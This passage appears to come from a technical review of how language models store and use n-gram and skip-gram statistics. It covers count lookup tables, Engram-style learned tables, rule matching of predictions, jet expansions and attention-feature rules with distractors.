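### Supplying the counts from outside

If early layers spend weights on short-range statistics, a model that receives those statistics ready-made should do better. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, tested this with a method called COUNT. Before training, they counted which tokens follow each run of up to six tokens in a large text collection, and stored the most frequent continuations of every common run in a table of up to 797 gigabytes. At each position, the model looks up the runs that end at the current token, from a single token up to six. It then adds the following vector to the token's embedding:

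$$f = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k} S(b_k\mid h_j)\; u_{b_k}$$

Here $h_j$ is one of the $J$ matching runs, $b_k$ is one of its eight most frequent continuations, and $S(b_k\mid h_j)$ is usually the share of the run's occurrences that $b_k$ follows. If "all" follows "thanks for" 44 percent of the time and "the" follows it 33 percent of the time, that run contributes $0.44\,u_{\text{all}} + 0.33\,u_{\text{the}}$, plus similar terms for its other six continuations. The vectors come from the model's unembedding matrix, so the table adds no weights to train.

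Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters with and without the table. They estimate that an ordinary transformer would need 46 to 89 percent more computation to reach the same loss on general text, and 6 to 56 percent more on answers to test questions. The estimates exclude the work of combining the vectors, which slowed training by 2 to 7 percent in the largest model.

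The choice of vectors fits what Chang and Bergen found about the first layer. Rows of $W_U$ worked better than the corresponding token embeddings, which still lowered the loss on general text but did worse on test questions. A vector built from $W_U$ already points toward likely next tokens, so the first layer has to rotate it less, though Magnusson and colleagues did not measure the angles.

They also tried mixing the counts into the final probabilities. This helped less, and including the mixture during training was no better than adding it afterward. The output version also uses only the longest matching run, while the input version averages over several, because a model can learn to correct a noisy guess at the input, but nothing comes after the output to correct a mistake there.

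Sequences longer than bigrams also contribute to these gains. In a model with 190 million parameters, training with counts of sequences up to six tokens long worked better than training with counts of sequences up to three. Magnusson and colleagues do not report a version trained with bigram counts only.

Because the table holds counts rather than learned weights, anyone can read or correct a row, or replace the whole table, without retraining. Giving a table of counts from mathematical, medical or legal text a weight of one quarter lowered the loss on questions from that field.

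### Learned n-gram tables and early layers

A table can also hold learned vectors in place of counts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that uses the last two or three tokens to look up vectors in large tables. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the residual stream before adding them. Even the shortest lookup uses one more token of context than a bigram model, so Engram's results concern short-range patterns in general.

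Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which replace each large MLP with many small ones and use only a few per token. In one model, lookup tables with 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of the experts. Both models had the same training data and the same number of active parameters per token, but the model with tables had a lower loss on held-out text (1.622 versus 1.634) and a higher accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (55.9 versus 50.9 percent). Smaller models did best with 20 to 25 percent of their inactive parameters in the tables and lost the advantage at about 60 percent, so lookup complements computation but doesn't replace it.

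It is surprising that a table of short phrases improves reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the table doing some of the early layers' work. They cite an earlier analysis of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which a model's vector for "Wales" represents the country at first, a royal title around the fourth layer, and Diana only at the sixth. Looking up "Princess of Wales" in a table could supply the title immediately. In their large model with tables, the vectors at layer 5 are most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without tables. That comparison used the last tokens of names, the kind of phrase that a table handles best, so the effective gain in depth may be smaller on other text.

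Results on where to place the lookup table also point to the early layers. In a 12-layer model, a single table helped most at the second layer and progressively less in deeper layers. *Beyond N-gram* (2026) likewise found early layers more sensitive than late ones when only one layer received a lookup. But adding lookups to every layer worked much better, so later layers can use them too. *Lngram* (2026), a variant whose lookups use a model's internal vectors instead of its tokens, also attributes its gains to relieving the early layers of work.

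Switching off the tables in the trained model cut its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, to 29 percent of the original, while its score on a reading comprehension test fell only to 93 percent. The model had never run without its tables, which probably exaggerates the damage, but the difference between the two scores suggests that much of its factual recall had come to depend on the tables.

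Large models now include such tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables, in addition to 552 billion other parameters. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a 125-billion-parameter model with another 51 billion parameters of tables in a single early layer. It reports that enlarging the tables kept lowering the loss after accuracy on tests had stopped improving.

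Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, built two models with Engram-style tables, but training almost completely closed the gates in both. Deleting the larger model's 1.77 billion table parameters changed its loss by less than 0.001 nats. Vollmer suggests the tables contributed so little because too many phrases shared the same rows and because the first two layers already used a built-in convolution to combine each token with the three before it. The gate may also have contributed to the problem because, unlike Engram's, it reads only the residual stream and cannot compare it with the retrieved vector.

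If the convolutions were the cause, a table helps only when it supplies something that would otherwise be harder for the early layers to learn. A mask search on a model trained with COUNT could test this for bigrams. If the first MLP of an ordinary model holds bigram statistics because nothing else provides them, a model that receives the counts at its input should need far fewer weights in that MLP to predict bigrams.

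## Describing full language models with n-gram and skip-gram rules

Bigram subnetworks show that trained language models contain n-gram statistics, but not how much of a model's behavior those statistics can describe. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured this by searching for an n-gram rule to match each of a model's predictions. Other researchers extracted rules from the weights of full models, much as Elhage and colleagues did with one-layer models, and found both skip-trigrams and rules that a list of skip-trigrams would miss.

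### Matching each prediction with a rule

Nguyen's rules use up to seven of the most recent tokens. A rule can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For the context "the tired dog", keeping all three tokens gives the counts of what followed "the tired dog" in the training data. Dropping "tired" gives the counts for "the dog". Replacing "tired" with a wildcard gives the combined counts for every three-token sequence that starts with "the" and ends with "dog", such as "the brown dog". The last two rules resemble skip-trigrams, although a skip-trigram allows a gap of any length.

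For every prediction, Nguyen compared the model's probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ from each of several hundred rules, and picked the rule with the smallest distance

$$d(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_t |p_t - q_t|$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. The table shows how often the rule's top token matched the model's. The first model has 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, and the second has 1.4 billion and was trained on Wikipedia. Neither model saw the test text during training.

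| Available rules | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram table | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Longest recent run found in the training data, up to 7 tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best recent run of up to 7 tokens | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Same, with the option to drop tokens | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Same, with wildcards too | 78.0% | 65.0% |

A complete bigram table therefore matches a full model's top token only about a quarter of the time. Measuring distance by the largest single difference in probability raises the last row slightly, to 78.9 and 67.7 percent.

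For the last three rows, Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. The second row always uses the longest run available, so the 21-point gap between it and the last row reflects both richer rules and picking the best of several hundred after the fact.

If the best rule is chosen after seeing the model's prediction, even a useless set of rules can match the model's top token every time. The set only needs one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token a probability of 1. Nguyen points out that such rules would usually be far from the model's full distribution. If the model gives two tokens equal probability and no others any, the distance is 0.5. With the real rules, the average distance on the stories fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. This rules out the trivial explanation, but a distance of 0.27 still means that more than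 a quarter of the probability is on the wrong tokens. On Wikipedia, the distance was 0.39.

Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model, not an explanation, because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit next. Much of the model's skill may lie in choosing the rule. Late in training, the best-fitting rules kept getting better at predicting the actual next token, even when their distance from the model had stopped shrinking. Similarly, increasing the model's size from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised its accuracy on Wikipedia from 50.0 to 54.9 percent, while its agreement with the best rule barely changed, from 63.8 to 65.0 percent.

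Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different orders. When the five made similar predictions, a simple rule was usually close to them, even in contexts that were rare in the training data. No single rule could match all five models when their predictions differed.

In a smaller experiment on bigram statistics alone, Nguyen gave single tokens to an ordinary transformer and to one that could attend only to the current token. The restricted model's predictions were much closer to the bigram probabilities. An ordinary model almost never has to predict from a single token during training, so storing an exact bigram table would do little to reduce its loss. Both models were less accurate for rare tokens.

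### Similar predictions from different architectures

An n-gram rule can match a model's predictions without resembling the computation behind them. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, Mamba and RWKV on the same text in the same order, from six random initializations each. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the models' log-probabilities for words in the test sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures. A rule that fits the transformer should therefore fit the other two almost as well. But Mamba and RWKV don't have standard attention, so they can't be using a transformer's QK and OV circuits.

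Michaelov and colleagues also avoid much of the hindsight problem, because their three-quantity formula uses the same weights for every test word. The fitted weights show that, even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than expected from those words' 5-gram probabilities alone. Nguyen's flexible choice of rules could hide this bias.

Proofs that transformers can represent n-gram models also don't show that transformers rely on n-gram statistics in practice, as *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) points out. In its experiments, transformers trained on data from artificial n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities did worse than count-based methods. Counting is the natural solution for such data, so this is some evidence that transformers don't simply store tables of counts.

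### Bigram tables without any text

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extracts n-gram tables from a model's weights without running the model on any text. For a one-layer attention-only model, multiplying out the weights gives exact tables. MLPs and normalization prevent this in a full model because they are nonlinear, so their output for a sum generally differs from the sum of their outputs for each term.

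Their solution is based on jets, which are Taylor expansions cut off after a chosen number of terms. The simplest version replaces a function of a sum with a weighted average:

$$f(x_1 + x_2) = w_1 f(x_1) + w_2 f(x_2) + \text{remainder}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

For example, let $f$ set negative numbers to zero and leave the others unchanged, and let $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -1$. The true value is $f(x_1 + x_2) = f(2) = 2$. With equal weights, the average is $(3 + 0)/2 = 1.5$, so the remainder is 0.5. The equation is always exact because the remainder is defined as the true value minus the average.

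Repeating this step through the layers splits the model into paths from input to output, plus a remainder. Chen and colleagues build their tables from three kinds of path:

- The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, with the final normalization included, gives a bigram table.
- A path through a single MLP also depends only on the current token, so every MLP has its own bigram table.
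- A path through a single attention layer can depend on two tokens, which gives a table of trigrams or skip-trigrams.

A bigram table records the score of every possible next token when each token in the vocabulary is run along the path. The attention tables leave out position vectors, so they don't distinguish adjacent tokens from distant ones.

The tables suggest roles for individual components, and Chen and colleagues tested some of these roles by removing the component. In Llama 2 7B, two MLPs promote the ending "-ing". Removing one lowered the relevant logits by 14.6, and removing the other lowered them by 9.7. A drop of 9.7 in a token's logit divides its odds by about 16,000.

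The attention heads gave much weaker results. The table for one first-layer head in OLMo-7B includes the skip-trigram "for … use → purposes", as in "for personal use purposes". Removing this head lowered the logit by only 0.0019, which changes the odds by about 0.2 percent. The largest effect among the four heads listed was 0.157, for a head associated with mathematics and LaTeX. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may have the same effect, and that their tables omit paths through both attention and MLPs. Either way, a recognizable phrase in a head's table is poor evidence that the head contributes much to predicting it.

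### Comparing models by their tables

If two models share a vocabulary, their tables have the same rows and columns, so researchers can compare them entry by entry even if the architectures differ. Chen and colleagues used this to follow OLMo-7B through 555,000 steps of pretraining. The top pairs were nonsense at first, but after about 200,000 steps most were ordinary phrases such as "at least" and "its own". The table kept approaching its final form long after the loss had almost stopped improving.

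The score for "least" after "at" rose early in training and later fell, while the score for "sure" after "make" was still rising at the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned how many other words can follow "at". The score could also have fallen because other components had begun to predict "least", since the tables cover only a few paths and training changes which path produces which prediction.

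They also compared Llama 2 7B with Code Llama, a version that Meta trained further on code. New high-scoring pairs included "**" followed by "kwargs", a common expression in Python. This is encouraging evidence for the method, since training on code should have this kind of effect.

A comparison with the chat version of Llama 2 is harder to interpret. Meta trained that version on human feedback, partly to make it less offensive, and its score on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell from 21.25 to 0. Chen and colleagues found that the total probability the bigram tables gave to pairs of words from a list of toxic terms fell by only 2 percent, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. They concluded that the training had hidden the toxic associations without removing them.

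Their tests with prompts support that conclusion. Without an explicit prompt, the chat model produced toxic text 23 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the original. With the most explicit prompts, the figures were 84 and 88 percent. The bigram total alone is weaker evidence, because if fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses context, the bigram tables would barely change regardless of what the model had learned about toxic language. Comparing the toxic pairs with a set of harmless ones would help separate these explanations.

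In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, a revised version of the paper, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the remainder can be large for n-gram tables, since a full model does much more than predict from one or two tokens. Both versions report that jet expansions closely match a model's logits, with average cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 1. But those figures come from a different use of the method, which splits a prediction on a given text into contributions from whole layers, so they don't show that the bigram tables approximate the model well.

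### Skip-gram rules between features

In layers after the first, a head's input vectors already combine information from many tokens, so a table over tokens no longer describes them. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tokens with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express each of a model's vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as Canadian cities.

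Let $d_k$ be the direction of an input feature $k$, and let $u$ be the direction used to detect a feature in a head's output. Two numbers replace the entries of the OV and QK tables:

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^T W_V^T u, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^T W_Q^T W_K d_k$$

Two quantities form a skip-gram rule when both are high. One measures how much attending to feature $k$ activates the output feature. The other measures how strongly a current token with feature $q$ attends to an earlier token with feature $k$. In the paper's illustration, a Canadian city earlier in the text and the current word "speaks" make "English" more likely. The rule covers Vancouver, Toronto and every other token that activates the city feature, so it can replace many separate skip-trigrams.

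Friedman and colleagues applied this to all the attention heads of GPT-2 small. The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so a single head has about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, they kept the 100 input features with the highest value scores and the 100 best matches for each, leaving 10,000 candidate rules. They then ranked these either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring how much the output feature's activation depended on each pair in a small sample of text. The second ranking found more of the active examples with fewer rules but produced more false positives.

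To test the rules, they sampled 100 output features per head. For each feature, they collected the 100 text openings that activated it most strongly and 100 random openings that did not activate it. (The paper's appendix gives 150 of each.) They used part of this text to choose the rules and the rest to test them. A set of rules predicts that the feature is active if any of its rules matches.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, and some features need far fewer. A single rule explains most of the behavior of one first-layer feature, which responds mainly to "If … then". Another feature responds to many texts about cars, and its rules include "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat". The descriptions were generally less accurate in later layers, even with more rules. The rules are also harder to read in later layers, because someone has to work out what the input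 features mean, whereas in the first layer each input feature corresponds closely to particular tokens.

The test is easier than it looks because a random opening that doesn't activate the "If … then" feature will usually contain neither word, so even a crude rule will correctly predict no activation. The difficult cases are texts that match a rule but don't activate the feature, and random sampling rarely finds them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The accuracy figures also treat a feature as either on or off, so a rule's score doesn't fall even if its estimate of how active the feature is is badly wrong.

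### Absence rules and the "twitter" feature

Some of those difficult cases have a systematic cause. One feature in the first layer activates at the end of a web address, and its strongest rule is "://" followed later by "com". It activates on the address of a CNBC video but not on Twitter's address. The scores for the current token "com" show why:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score |
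|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The token "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" than to "://", and "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the feature, so it suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". If "://" would otherwise get all the attention and "twitter" takes half of it, the head's contribution falls from 0.119 to 0.056. Only 0.0035 of that drop comes from the negative value score of "twitter", and the rest comes from the lost attention.

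This is competition for attention in a real model, similar to the switch that Shlegeris imagined for Python keywords. Friedman and colleagues call the result an absence rule, because the feature depends on "twitter" being absent. Someone who looked only at the texts that most activate the feature would probably label it "end of a web address" and miss the exception.

They call a feature like "twitter" a distractor and searched for others automatically. For each output feature's strongest rule, they looked for an input feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. The reported share of features with a distractor is over a quarter in the abstract (for the first layer), over a third in the introduction, and a majority in the results section. The appendix breaks the share down by layer and reports that distractors become more common in higher layers, which may explain part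 of the difference.

A distractor in the weights matters only if it appears in text that matches the rule it suppresses. Between 5 and 25 percent of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average. To test whether the distractor caused this, Friedman and colleagues took texts that activated a first-layer feature and added the distractor word at the beginning. Activation fell, and it fell further as they added more copies, up to four. This is good evidence that competition affects heads in a language model trained on ordinary text, though it doesn't measure how much the model's next-token predictions change.

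Friedman and colleagues also found a first-layer feature that tends to become more active as the word "games" appears more often. They call this a counting rule, which a head can implement by dividing its attention between the repeated word and a start-of-text marker. They give only a few examples, so it is unclear how common such rules are.

### Several interactions at once

A skip-gram rule attributes the attention between the current token and an earlier one to a single feature of each. Kamath and colleagues found several pairs of features contributing to attention in the Aunt Sally text, and in another text that mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later stops after "Aunt Mary". The heads that retrieve "Sue" match the current "Mary" with a feature marking the earlier token as following "Mary". They also match features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions, and neither pair alone accounts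 for the attention score.

Friedman and colleagues also assume that the features that attract attention are those that affect the output. Heads that attend by position break this assumption. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists as an open question how far researchers can combine these two sides of attention into single features.

Kamath and colleagues also found a case in which a full model appears to solve the "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" problem with features instead of tokens. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, heads attend from the color word to "banana", but the correct output depends on the combination of color and object. Yellow should lead to a feature for plausible properties, and red to one for statements that don't fit together.

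The model uses different heads for the two cases, as in the two-head solution for "keep". One set attends to "banana" when the color fits and writes the feature for plausible properties, while the other attends to it when the color doesn't fit and writes the feature for mismatches. When Kamath and colleagues replaced the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the model's answer changed to "No". The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

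Their method breaks down the attention scores but does not automatically identify which competing tokens drew attention away from others. Friedman and colleagues' search for distractors does this for one simple kind of competition. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 paper, instead looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys align, including some that correspond to categories of meaning.

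### Behavior, weights and the texts between them

To check whether a model still associates "at" with "least", we can use Nguyen's method to measure how closely the full model's predictions after "at" follow the training data. The method can't show which component is responsible, and its results cover only the tested texts.

A bigram table computed from the weights covers every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, including pairs that no test text contains, so it is useful for finding unwanted associations that nobody thought to test. But the rest of the model can cancel a high score, or predict a low-scoring pair by another path, so the scores alone don't determine what the full model will predict.

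Friedman and colleagues take candidate rules and distractors from the weights, and use text to check which of them occur together and whether they have the expected effect. This makes the rules easier to test than a table alone, but each set describes only one feature of one head. Even a perfect set would not explain what later layers do with that feature.

The methods could also be used to test one another. Nguyen's rules can keep, drop or ignore a token, but they can't express an exception such as "unless 'twitter' appeared earlier". One could add exceptions for the distractors that Friedman and colleagues found, extend the rules beyond seven tokens, and see whether they match GPT-2's predictions better on new text. To avoid the hindsight problem, one would have to derive the exceptions from the weights before looking at the predictions. An improvement would show that competition inside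 individual heads measurably affects the whole model's predictions.
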